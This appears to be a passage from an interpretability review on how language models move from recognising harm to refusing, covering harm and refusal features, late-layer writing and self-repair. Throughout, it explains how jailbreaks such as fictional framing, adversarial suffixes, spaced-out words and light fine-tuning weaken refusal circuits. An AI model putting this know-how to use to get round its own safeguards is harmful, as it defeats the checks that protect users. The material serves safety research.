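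A model can recognize a dangerous topic partway through a reply without refusing immediately. In the jailbreak with the hidden word "BOMB", described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Claude 3.5 Haiku began its second sentence with "To make a bomb,". By then, its features for making a bomb were about 80% as strong as on the plainly worded request, but the probability that it would break off with "I" and refuse was only about 5%. It usually finished the sentence, and then features for harmful requests combined with features for new sentences to produce "However" and a refusal.

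### From harm features to refusal features

Yeo and colleagues ran the most cited experiment on this link, using sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they used attribution patching to find the features that mattered most for refusal. They classed the features that appeared in all seven lists as refusal features (seven in Gemma, ten in Llama) and the rest, which often stood for topics such as violence or drugs, as harm features. They then suppressed the harm features and measured how active the refusal features were on the tokens just before the reply. As a control, they suppressed random sets of features a hundred times larger.

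| Effect of suppressing | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm features: fall in refusal features | 48% | 51% |
| Random features: fall in refusal features | 5% | 19% |
| Harm features: fall in the probability of "I" | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Random features: fall in the probability of "I" | 0.06 | 0.04 |

A separate comparison by Yeo and colleagues comes closer to testing the third prediction. They suppressed the harm features while freezing the refusal features at their original values. This reduced refusals only a little in Llama, so most of the harm features' influence there seems to pass through the refusal features. It reduced refusals more in Gemma, and the researchers suspect that harm features active on the last few tokens of the prompt affect refusal directly. The results of the two experiments can't simply be subtracted, because one measured the probability of a single word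 and the other judged whole replies. The remaining effect in Gemma is also not necessarily direct, since every other later component could still change in response.

The 48% and 51% figures also need caution. Yeo and colleagues pushed the harm features well below zero, a state that no prompt produces, instead of just switching them off, so an ordinary ablation would probably have had a smaller effect. They also drew all their candidates from features that point roughly along the refusal direction, and separated harm from refusal by how many categories a feature served, regardless of its layer. Some of the features they counted as harm features may therefore be refusal features for a single topic.

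Disguised requests can test this view without intervening on the model. Yeo and colleagues took requests that a model refused when they were worded plainly but answered when they were disguised, and compared its features on the two versions. In Llama, the disguise lowered the refusal features by 40% and the harm features by only 10%, as expected if the jailbreak blocked the step from harm to refusal. In Gemma, the figures were 73% and 49%, so the disguise also hid much of the harm. *HARC* (2026) likewise reports that jailbreaks suppress both signals before the model starts its reply. It also reports that fine-tuning models to couple the harm and refusal directions made them safer without reducing their general abilities.

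Searching backwards from the refusal direction gives a compatible picture. In the Gemma 2 study of hugging and bacteria, the features that most increased the refusal direction corresponded to harmful readings of the prompt, while harmless readings decreased it most. For the hugging prompt, the features behind the harmless reading included ones for greetings, farewells and social gestures. The researchers changed activations only on the prompt's tokens, so after the first word of the refusal, the added feature could influence the refusal's subject only through attention.

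Lindsey and colleagues found the same order in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they looked beyond individual prompts. A cross-layer transcoder lets researchers estimate how strongly features are connected in general, based on weights and how often the features are active together. Tracing back from a feature for harmful requests led to features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer systems, and tracing forwards led to refusal features deeper in the model. Across 200 varied harmful prompts, a few dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and these features were strongly connected to each other.

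The features for particular dangers were mostly active on ordinary text of the kind used in pretraining, while the general harmful-request features were mostly active in conversations with a user. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns about many kinds of harm during pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects them to a general feature that triggers refusal. This would explain why further fine-tuning can undo the refusals without removing the model's ability to recognize harm.

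### Upstream features that have no effect

A feature can be active on the right words before a refusal and still have no effect on it. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, give a harmless example. When a user asks an Anthropic model for the colour of grass, two middle-layer features are active on the same token. Both respond to text about green and directly promote words for green. Inhibiting one changes the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the other leaves the answer unchanged, because that feature mainly feeds features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes.

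The same researchers tested whether a feature's connections to later features help identify which features matter. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the model's answer when inhibited, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank them. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, the feature that changed the answer scored 0.457 when Opus saw only text that activated each feature. Adding the words that each feature directly promotes improved the score to 0.446, while adding its downstream features instead improved it to 0.381. This fits the view that a feature acts mostly through other features, but the gain is modest and ten groups is a small sample.

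In safety research, the best warning comes from Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how to make a "B O M B", spelled with spaces, and it refused. The attribution graph looked much like the one for a plainly worded request. But the model gave nearly the same refusal when asked how to *detect* a "B O M B". One of the bomb features in the graph was even more active on a plainly worded question about detecting bombs, which the model answers, so that feature can't have been enough to cause the refusal. When Chen and Lindsey traced the harmful-request features further back, they mostly reached error nodes, so the cause is unknown. The model may have learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak.

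Results on base models and probes can show that a model represents harm before it refuses. The harm signal may cause the refusal, or both may depend on something else. Only an intervention can show whether the signal causes the refusal, and then only for the features and prompts in the experiment.

### Safety features that redirect attention

The best-documented safety feature that works through attention is the one, mentioned earlier, that interferes with multiple-choice answers. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-option questions. The model answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added statements of harmful intent.

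The attention heads that select the answer often failed to favour the right option, even though a feature marking the correct answer was still more active on that option in about 93% of cases. This is evidence against the explanation that the model looks up the right answer as usual and a late layer then swaps it for the wrong one, since the heads would then still favour the right option. Suppressing the single refusal feature that interferes with these heads brought accuracy back to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads, which determine what those heads attend to, worked just as well. This second intervention left the feature's direct effect on the logits unchanged, so that effect can't explain the recovery.

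The refusal feature interacts with harm features on the text that the heads read, and this interaction lowers attention. It was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. Changing the harm features had less predictable results. Suppressing them on the correct option did not reliably restore the right answer, while strengthening them on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Goel and colleagues think that recognition of harm may be spread over many features and layers, whereas the refusal feature is easy to disable at a single layer. They present all this as preliminary, but it is a good example of a refusal feature with a large indirect effect, which would be unexpected if only harm features acted indirectly.

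A single attention head can also act through later heads. Frank looked for heads that carry information from a politically sensitive prompt towards a refusal, and identified one in layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. This head attends to the sensitive word on sensitive prompts and to punctuation on matched harmless prompts. Just after layer 17, it contributes more towards refusal than all but one other head, but at the output it is no longer in the top 20 and its direct contribution is under 1% of the total. Frank calls it a gate because removing it weakened five of six later heads that amplify the signal, by 5 to 26%. In the smaller Phi-4-mini, removing a similar head weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for random heads at similar depths.

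Frank says the gate is causally necessary, but the effect is statistically clear but not large. Replacing the Qwen head's output with its output on a harmless prompt reduced the overall push towards refusal by 1.1%. In 12 models from six developers, the figure for the best candidate ranged from 1.0% to 8.4%. If a head's direct contribution is under 1% and its total effect is 1.1%, the indirect part could be most of the total or very little of it. The weakening of the amplifiers is better evidence that the head works through later components, though it can't show that refusal as a whole depends on the head.

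### Safety features that another feature holds down

A feature can also influence refusal by keeping a later feature inactive. The worked example needs only one addition. Let *S* be a feature for fiction, which has no direct effect on the logits but lowers the refusal feature *R*:

*R* = max(0, 1 + 0.5*H* − 0.75*S*)

As before, the refuse-minus-comply difference is 0.1*H* + 2*R*. The backup feature is left out.

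| Prompt | *H* | *S* | *R* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6.4 |
| Same request, framed as fiction | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Framed as fiction, *H* removed | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Framed as fiction, *S* removed | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6.4 |

The fictional framing lowers the model's preference for refusing from 6.4 to 0.4, entirely through its effect on *R*. Direct logit attribution on the fictional version would give both *S* and *R* a score of zero, *R* because it is now inactive. The harm feature is as strong as before, but removing it now lowers the difference by only 0.4. All of that effect is direct, so the feature's direct share has risen from 9% to 100% without any change in the model. Yeo and colleagues saw something similar in Gemma. Once the word "fictional" in a jailbreak had suppressed the refusal features, suppressing the harm features as well made much less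 difference.

Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, searched for such suppression in five Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with up to eight billion parameters. They used transcoders to pick 50 features per model that were more active on refused harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Between 78 and 100% of these features turned at least one refusal into compliance when ablated. Changing one refusal is a weak criterion, but ablating the strongest feature in each model changed between 54 and 83% of the refusals tested.

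They then used an automated attack to reword refused requests until the model complied, without changing what the requests asked for. They measured the suppression of each feature by adding up the negative connections from other active features, weighted by those features' activity. In Qwen3-8B, suppression more than tripled for two of the most important features, and their activity fell by more than half. Of 30 features in three models, 20 became less active under the attack, and suppression had risen for 19 of those 20.

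These figures come from connection weights, so they show the suppression that the transcoders predict. To test whether this suppression affects behaviour, Swain and Dutta kept the prompt fixed and strengthened the suppressing features. At the highest strength they used, the suppressed features lost 42% of their activity on average and 29% of refusals became compliance. When they strengthened random features from the same layers instead, the figures were 6% and 5%. This experiment measures the suppressors' total effect. The suppressors may also have affected the output directly or acted on other refusal features, which could be tested by holding the target feature at its original strength while strengthening its suppressors.

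The reverse experiment gives a reason to suspect other routes. Weakening the suppressors or restoring the suppressed feature rarely brought back the refusal on a successful jailbreak, whereas either would have been enough in the worked example. Swain and Dutta conclude that refusal depends on several features at once. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues also report in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* that some refusal features stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed, which makes single-feature tests harder to interpret.

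The location of the suppressed features does not fit this view well. In Qwen3-8B, all 50 were in the last seven layers, and 52% were in the final layer, where a feature can affect the next token only directly. The suppressors act through later features, but many of those features affect the output directly. In Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, important features appeared from layer 9 onwards.

### A harder test in a multilingual model

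Models often refuse a request in English but comply with the same request in a language for which they had less training data. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, investigated why this happens in Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer model for English and the major Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They used pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

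At layer 11, the harm directions for the six languages were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model recognises harm in every language and that the gap arises afterwards. This is probably mostly right, but weaker recognition in the Indian languages could explain some of the gap. The harm direction was about a third shorter in those languages than in English, and probes were about seven percentage points less accurate.

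The harm direction was almost at right angles to the change in the residual stream that accompanies a refusal, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 at every layer. This fits the idea of two separate mechanisms but is limited evidence for it, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles, and a later layer can read one direction and write another. The angle also doesn't determine the direct effect of harm, which depends on the angle between the harm direction and the output matrix's vector for a refusing word.

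In a more demanding test, the researchers added the harm direction at layer 10 and followed it through the rest of the model. At each later layer, they multiplied the residual stream by the output matrix to see how likely a refusing word would be if the model stopped there, and compared the result with an unaltered run.

| After layer | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in log-probability of a refusing word (nats) | +1.70 | +1.62 | +0.62 | −1.31 |

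Kompella and Mahajan say the effect fades within about two layers, although in their own figures most of the decline came after layer 12. No effect remained at the output. On the view that harm features work through later features, later layers should instead amplify the signal.

But when the researchers added the same direction at every step of the reply, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously complied with. It also refused 4% of harmless requests. A random direction of the same size produced refusals for about 13% of the harmful requests. In a separate comparison, adding the direction at layers 5, 8 and 10 restored between 80 and 93% of refusals, while adding it at layer 12 restored 47% and at layer 14 restored 29%. If the harm direction acted directly on the output, adding it at layer 14 should have worked about as well. The decline suggests that layers in the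 middle of the model have to process it first.

This model reasons in writing before it answers, which helps reconcile the two results. In the unaltered run, the log-probability of a refusing word was −38 nats, so there was practically no chance that a refusal would come next, with or without a harm signal. Over many steps, though, the signal could change the reasoning, and the model would then read its own reasoning and refuse. Because this effect depends on the text the model generates, it would not appear in either the direct or the indirect effect on a single prediction. A researcher who measured only the next token could conclude that the harm direction was irrelevant in a model where it decides most of the outcomes.

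So far, the evidence for this explanation comes from one model. Kompella and Mahajan repeated parts of the study on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English, but they used a version that doesn't write out its reasoning. They also tried steering Sarvam-30B along the refusal direction, taken from the point where the model gives its verdict. The model refused in at most one of five attempts, far less often than with the harm direction, but five attempts are too few to settle much.

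## The view that late layers write the safety decision directly

Some researchers think the last layers of a model decide whether it refuses. A model can recognise harm and still comply, so recognition alone can't determine its behaviour. On this view, the behaviour depends on whether components near the output add more to the scores of refusing words or to those of complying words, and anyone who wants to know what the model will do should look there. *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan's study of Sarvam-30B, instead places the decision to refuse early in the model and leaves the last layers to carry it out.

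On this view, the safety decision stays open until the late layers, which then settle it by writing directly to the logits. Evidence that the decision is settled late is not necessarily evidence that it is written directly, because a layer two-thirds of the way through a model can still affect the logits indirectly, through the remaining third of the layers.

### Where models write refusal

The broadest evidence comes from Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, who compared 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with their chat-trained versions. At each point in a model, they read logits off the residual stream, as if the model stopped there, and computed

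refusal evidence = log Σ exp(logits of refusing words) − log Σ exp(logits of complying words).

A layer's refusal writing is the refusal evidence just after the layer minus the refusal evidence just before it. The researchers averaged this difference over harmful prompts and subtracted the average over harmless ones, so a layer that pushes equally towards refusal on every prompt scores zero.

In all 18 chat models, the MLP layers together wrote more refusal than the attention layers. Chat training increased the MLP layers' writing in every pair of base and chat models, but probes detected harm about equally well before and after training. The last quarter of the network supplied a median of 23% of the MLP layers' positive writing in base models and 64% in chat models. This shift towards later layers is less certain than the increase in strength, because the main comparison measured base models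 at the end of the plain input and chat models at the end of a chat template. When Weng and colleagues used the same input and position for six pairs, the increase held in all six, but the depth profile varied from model to model.

Refusal writing is close to direct logit attribution with the scale recomputed at each step, so it does not measure a layer's effect on refusal through later layers. Late layers would score highly even if they only passed on a decision made earlier. The comparison with base models is more informative. Base models also have late layers, but their MLP layers favoured refusing words hardly more than matched sets of other words (a ratio of 1.1, compared with 4.2 after chat training).

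MLP layers may not dominate every kind of refusal. Frank found that they accounted for only about 23% of the direct push towards refusal in Qwen3-8B on a varied set of politically sensitive prompts.

Kompella and Mahajan ran a causal test on the last layers of Sarvam-30B. Direct logit attribution showed that the last MLP layer added 2.5 to the logit for refusing and the last attention layer subtracted 2.0. When they halved that attention layer's output, the model refused 54% of the harmful requests it had previously complied with. It also refused one of 35 harmless requests, and its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose by only 9%. Only one MLP layer follows that attention layer, so the effect on each token must be direct or nearly so.

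This is good evidence that a late component can change the outcome. It is weaker evidence that the decision normally happens there, because the model reasons in writing before it answers, and a small effect on every token can add up. The last MLP layer favours refusal, but doubling its output produced degraded text instead of clean refusals.

A late component can also act indirectly. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, gradients showed that attention at layer 40 opposed refusal about as strongly as the MLP at layer 47 supported it. But direct logit attribution showed almost no role for attention, so attention at layer 40 apparently works through later layers.

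### What harmless fine-tuning breaks

In the fine-tuning study mentioned at the start, Guo and colleagues used versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B that had received extra safety training and gave no harmful answers on a standard test. They fine-tuned these models on 100 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary, harmless instructions. The models then gave harmful answers to 60 to 86% of the test requests. Other skills declined much less. Accuracy on science questions, for example, fell by about 14 percentage points in Llama and 5 in Qwen.

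To see what had changed, the researchers measured the scores of refusing and complying words after each layer. In the safe model, the scores of refusing words rose through the late layers and ended higher than those of complying words. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal signal survived and refusing words still gained, but complying words rose earlier and further and outweighed them.

The damage was also easy to repair. Ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to zero. Starting each reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", without retraining, cut them from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of Llama and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model still recognises harm. The result with ten examples is reasonable evidence of that, but the prefix result is not, because a model might continue an apology into a refusal whatever the request. Testing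 the prefix on harmless requests would help show whether this happens.

The patching experiment is the one most often cited as evidence that late layers make the decision. The researchers copied the safe model's residual stream into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time, at the position that produces the first word of the reply. Patching deeper layers restored more of the lost preference for refusing, reaching 96.9% at the last layer.

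The experiment could hardly have produced any other figure. The final state is the sum from which the model computes its logits, so copying it must restore nearly everything, wherever the two models first diverged. The missing 3% presumably comes from fine-tuning's changes to the final rescaling and the output matrix. In the worked example, copying the final state of the untouched run into the run without *H* would restore all 4.4 of the lost difference, even though *H* is an early feature.

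The weaker results at earlier layers are more informative. If fine-tuning had damaged only the early layers, a state copied from the original model halfway through should have led to a refusal, because the later layers would have processed it as before. Copying it there had a weaker effect than copying it later, which suggests that the later layers had changed too. The test is not conclusive, because the researchers copied the state at only one token position, and the later attention layers still read the fine-tuned model's own activations at the request's tokens.

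Guo and colleagues also measured how strongly the probability of a refusal responds to small changes in each layer's weights. Fine-tuning multiplied this sensitivity by 11.2 in the output weights of the last MLP layer, compared with 1.2 for science answers. Sensitivity for refusals fell in the middle layers. These measurements show where refusal has become fragile, but fine-tuning may have damaged it in a different place.

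### Skipping layers after harm is detectable

Li and Harris studied a similar failure in FlexiDepth, a version of Llama 3 8B that can skip any of its last 16 layers to save computation. On a set of adversarial requests, skipping layers raised the rate of harmful answers from 8% to 42%.

Recognition was not the obstacle. At layer 16, before any skipping, a probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946, meaning that it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 95% of the time. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 received a harmful answer although the probe at layer 20 had classed them as dangerous. (Because probes only detect correlation, these 62 cases don't prove that the model had a usable warning.)

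Li and Harris then switched single later layers on or off while the model processed the prompt. When asked for a fake news report about a government disaster, the model refused with layer 21 on and wrote the report with it off. Such reversals were rare. Skipping one layer turned six refusals into harmful answers, and running one turned a single harmful answer into a refusal, while 170 other refusals didn't change. One late layer can therefore reverse the outcome, but most refusals in the sample didn't depend on the layer that was switched.

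The location of the important layers also counts against the route claim. On one set of prompts, half the answers were harmful. The researchers restored one skipped layer at a time during prompt processing:

| Layer restored | Harmful answers | Layers after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | – |
| 18 or 20 | 21.9% | 14 or 12 |
| 23 | 46.9% | 9 |
| 32 | 50.0% | 0 |

No later layer uses the output of layer 32, so restoring that output on the prompt can change only the first word of the reply, and only directly. Restoring it made no difference. The two interventions that worked best had a dozen or more later layers to act through, so they support the view that the decision is made somewhat past the middle of the model and then needs further processing.

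*HARC* reports a compatible pattern in the related Llama 3.1 8B, where the harm and refusal directions are closest together around layer 12 and furthest apart between layers 20 and 28. The three models in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* also seem to need the later computation for refusal. The model whose refusal direction was closest to its final orientation after one pass lost the least refusal when the passes stopped early.

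### A feature that writes the first word

The clearest example of direct writing involves a different kind of refusal. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B factual questions, many about events after its training data ended. The model sometimes refused with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023" and sometimes made up an answer.

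A sparse autoencoder on the output of the last block contained feature 2191, whose direction promotes variants of the word "as". The feature was active on every refusal and on 49% of the wrong answers. Kazei added its direction to the residual stream at the last prompt token for 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. On all 30, an added vector less than half as long as the stream's own made a refusing opener the most likely first word. Another feature, for apologies, was active on 97% of refusals, but adding its direction never made the model open with an apology.

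The push comes after the last block, where only the final rescaling and the output matrix remain, so its effect on the first word had to be direct. The experiment shows that one late feature is enough to write the opening, but it doesn't identify what normally activates that feature. Kazei describes the result as locating where the model writes its commitment, not the circuitry that computes it.

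Only about a third of the altered replies were refusals. The rest opened like refusals but went on to answer. Forcing the model to begin with "As", without touching its activations, gave about the same rate. This is expected from the architecture, because a push at this point can influence later words only through the token the model picks. Pushing the state away from refusal, along a direction taken from a probe, had a larger effect. It left only 17% of the original refusals intact and turned most of the others into wrong answers.

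How strongly a response's first words determine the rest probably depends on the model's training. In the Llama version where an apology cut harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1%, the first words almost entirely determined whether the model gave a harmful answer. Kazei didn't test harmful requests, and safety refusals could behave more like those in Llama than like the knowledge-cutoff refusals in Qwen.

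### Two kinds of refusal at three depths

Late features may also affect a refusal's wording more than the choice to refuse. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) studied how Gemma 2 9B, a 42-layer model, refuses harmful requests and questions about itself, such as what its system prompt says. For each kind of refusal, they picked the 250 sparse-autoencoder features whose activity rose most compared with ordinary questions, and ablated them at layer 9, 20 or 31. A language model then rated each reply's compliance from 0 to 5. The table gives the average increase in compliance.

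| Features ablated | Prompts | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Harmful requests | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Harm | Questions about the model | – | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Self-reference | Questions about the model | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

For harmful requests, the features at layer 9, which mostly stood for things like step-by-step guides and chemical reactions, had little effect. Refusal may not depend on those features, or later layers may make up for losing them. By layer 20 the effect was close to its full size. But layer 20 is in the middle of this model, and even layer 31 has ten layers after it, so none of these total effects shows that a layer writes the safety decision directly.

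At layer 31 the harm features represented apologies and warnings, and ablating them weakened both kinds of refusal. Khindkar and Povarova interpret the different depth profiles as evidence of two separate mechanisms. The overlap at layer 31 seems equally consistent with two separate detectors that share a late stage that produces the refusal.

The late ablation often changed the form of a refusal without removing it. Instead of "I cannot provide instructions", the model would write "This is a dangerous request". Of 20 harmful requests, 14 still drew a formal refusal after the ablation at layer 20, one drew a softer deflection and five drew neither. After the ablation at layer 31, 15 drew a formal refusal, three drew a softer deflection and two drew neither. With so few prompts, the difference between the layers could easily be chance.

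A separate experiment shows more clearly that a model's wording can change without much change in how often it refuses, although the intervention was at layer 20. The researchers added the harm direction while the model answered questions about itself. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but terms such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions of the same size produced at most 2.2. A monitor for safety-refusal vocabulary would therefore have registered a large change, although the model was refusing much as before.

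### Late writers that pass on an earlier decision

Critics of the late-decision view can accept nearly all of these results, because disabling a late component will change the output whether that component computes the decision or only relays it.

Arditi and colleagues give an example of attention heads whose output depends on their input. They found the eight heads that write most strongly along the refusal direction, then appended an adversarial suffix, a string designed to stop the model refusing. The heads' contributions fell sharply. Their weights hadn't changed, but their attention had moved from the harmful request to the suffix. Someone who examined only the heads' output would see that the refusal was missing but not why.

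Looking only at direct effects on the output can also misidentify the components behind a refusal. When Frank ranked all 1,152 attention heads in Qwen3-8B by their direct contribution to the logits, the top head was in the last layer. The layer-17 head whose removal weakens later heads ranked 149th on 24 pairs of prompts and 292nd on 120 pairs. The early head does not control refusal alone either. Removing its counterpart in Phi-4-mini left all 30 test refusals in place, whereas intervening on 26 heads across several layers reduced them to 18.

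One of the layer-skipping experiments suggests that the middle and later layers might play different roles in a refusal. Li and Harris gave Llama a harmless request for a tutorial on repairing login vulnerabilities. At layer 16, they replaced the state of the last prompt token with the state from a request about *exploiting* such vulnerabilities. The reply opened with "I am not capable of providing tutorials" and then outlined how to repair them. The replacement state, taken from halfway through the model, was enough to make the later layers open with a refusal, while the subject still came from the original request. This is a single example, but a random replacement of the same size did not have this effect.

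Weng and colleagues came closest to measuring how upstream attention affects refusal through later layers. They copied attention outputs between matched harmful and harmless prompts at selected upstream layers, which shifted the final preference for refusing. In most of the models and settings they tested, holding selected later MLP layers at their original outputs removed a substantial part of this shift, while holding later attention layers fixed instead removed much less. The late MLP layers do write the refusal, but part of what they write depends on attention further upstream.

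No experiment on a single model could show that a late layer determines the safety decision by itself, because every layer's output depends on the output of earlier layers. A fairer test would join the early layers of the safe Llama to the late layers of the fine-tuned one, and the reverse, then check which half determines whether the combined model refuses. If the late half does, fine-tuning changed the outcome there. To test whether a late layer's effect is direct, a researcher would also have to swap one late layer at a time and hold everything after it fixed.

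## The view that the split depends on how it is measured

A third view holds that the direct share of a safety feature's effect depends so heavily on the researcher's choices that a result like "mostly indirect" may reflect the method more than the model. The other two views treat this share as a fact about the model. The worked example with the harm feature *H*, the refusal feature *R* and the backup *B* shows how much the share can change while the model stays the same.

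| What the researcher does | Direct effect | Total effect | Direct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets *H* to 0, measures logits | 0.4 | 2.9 | 14% |
| Sets *H* to 2, measures logits | 0.2 | 2.2 | 9% |
| Treats *H* and *R* as one unit, sets both to 0, measures logits | 6.4 | 3.4 | 188% |
| Sets *H* to 0, measures the probability of refusing | 0.0008 | 0.028 | 3% |
| Starts without *H*, puts it back, measures the probability of refusing | 0.009 | 0.028 | 34% |

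The probabilities assume that the model chooses between one refusing word and one complying word. On the untouched run, the probability of refusal is so close to 1 that losing 0.4 logits barely changes it, but the same loss lowers it more once *H*'s indirect contribution is gone. A researcher who counted refusals would find no effect, because the model prefers refusing in all of these runs. The split also depends on the replacement model, since a cross-layer transcoder can make an indirect effect look entirely direct.

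### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found that two reasonable measures of a layer's importance disagreed in most layers of a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer version of Chinchilla. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and tracked the logit of its top answer. They used direct logit attribution to measure the direct effect of each attention and MLP layer at the last token. To measure the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts, one at a time.

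For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. It was expected to be at least as large, since ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that rely on it. The two measures correlated well only in the late layers. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, while the effects of the last few layers were almost entirely direct.

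To find out why, the researchers ablated one layer at a time and recomputed the direct effect of every later layer. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more, while the other attention layers barely changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. Many late MLP layers that had lowered the logit of the top answer on the untouched run also lowered it less after the ablation.

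A toy model shows how these responses differ. Let the output be *y* = *x* + *f*, where *x* is the component under study and *f* is everything that responds to it. With perfect erasure, *f* always equals −*x*, so the output is always zero. With perfect self-repair, *f* is zero on the untouched run but replaces the missing amount when *x* is ablated. Ablating *x* leaves the output unchanged in both cases, so its total effect is zero even though its direct effect may be large. But *x* normally supplies the whole output under self-repair and never influences it under erasure.

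Real compensation was only partial. It was strongest at the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, a layer with a direct effect of 1.0 would have a total effect of about 0.3 and a direct share above 300%. At layer 23, the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. Nearly all of the compensation there came from MLP layers that erased less. When the researchers ablated earlier layers, changes in later attention layers contributed more.

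Some of this disagreement between measures does not undermine the other two views. Early layers, including those that compute harmfulness, have little direct effect by any of these methods. The disagreement is largest from the middle of the model onwards, where most studies also place the refusal direction.

### Causes of self-repair

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because their Chinchilla model was trained without dropout. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for other causes by ablating single attention heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct effect that doesn't show up in the output. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit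 of the correct next word and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have repaired 0.3.

Many late heads in several model families showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. For some heads, the direct effect barely predicted how much ablation hurt the model's performance. On some tokens, the repair exceeded the original effect, so the model did better without the head.

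One cause is the final rescaling. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream, so the rescaling amplifies everything left in it. On the tokens where a head mattered most, this amplification alone made up for around 30% of the head's direct effect on average, though Rushing and Nanda treat that figure as a rough indication. The amplification doesn't require other components to act as backups, and it happens even when no attention or MLP layer follows the head.

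Another cause is called anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this effect. For one late head in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer compensated for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different prompts involve different neurons, so a researcher can't find the erasing neurons once and freeze them.

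The relative size of these causes depends on the experiment. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured how much each cause contributed to the repair on the task with Mary and John. When they removed ten heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model made up 0.97 logits of the loss. Heads that normally suppress the predicted name contributed 0.32 logits by suppressing it less, other heads and MLP layers contributed 0.51, and the rescaling contributed the remaining 0.14 or so.

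The same researchers compared models of different sizes after removing retrieval heads with a combined direct effect of 0.5 logits. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, the output recovered to slightly above its starting point. In the 12-billion-parameter version, it remained about 0.38 logits below. The same direct effect thus corresponded to a total effect near zero in one model and a substantial one in the other. Much of the work on refusal uses models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so its direct shares may not hold for larger models. However, the trend comes from a single task, and refusal could behave differently.

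### Backups and counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most compensation is already under way before any ablation, although the word "backup" suggests a component that becomes active only after something fails. They asked four chat models, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, whether factual statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed in one detail. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right answer.

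An ordinary ablation compares two states, with and without the component. Ahmad and colleagues instead moved the core through a series of values on a scale called the dose, *λ*. At *λ* = 1 the core has its normal value, at −1 it has its value on the partner statement, and at 0 it is halfway between. At each dose they measured how much every later unit contributed to the answer. A backup that switches on when the core fails would produce a flat line followed by a rise. The contributions mostly followed a straight line:

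contribution = *own* + *γλ*,

where *own* is the unit's contribution at *λ* = 0 and *γ* is how strongly it responds to the core. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the doses in between fairly well, explaining 65 to 91% of the variance depending on the model.

The slope was negative in 52 of the 68 units. The researchers call these 52 units counterweights because they oppose the core more strongly as it gets stronger. One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B lowered the preference for the right answer by 5.7 on the unmodified run and raised it by 8.7 once the core was pushed far enough in the opposite direction. An experimenter who saw only those two endpoints might well have called the neuron a backup.

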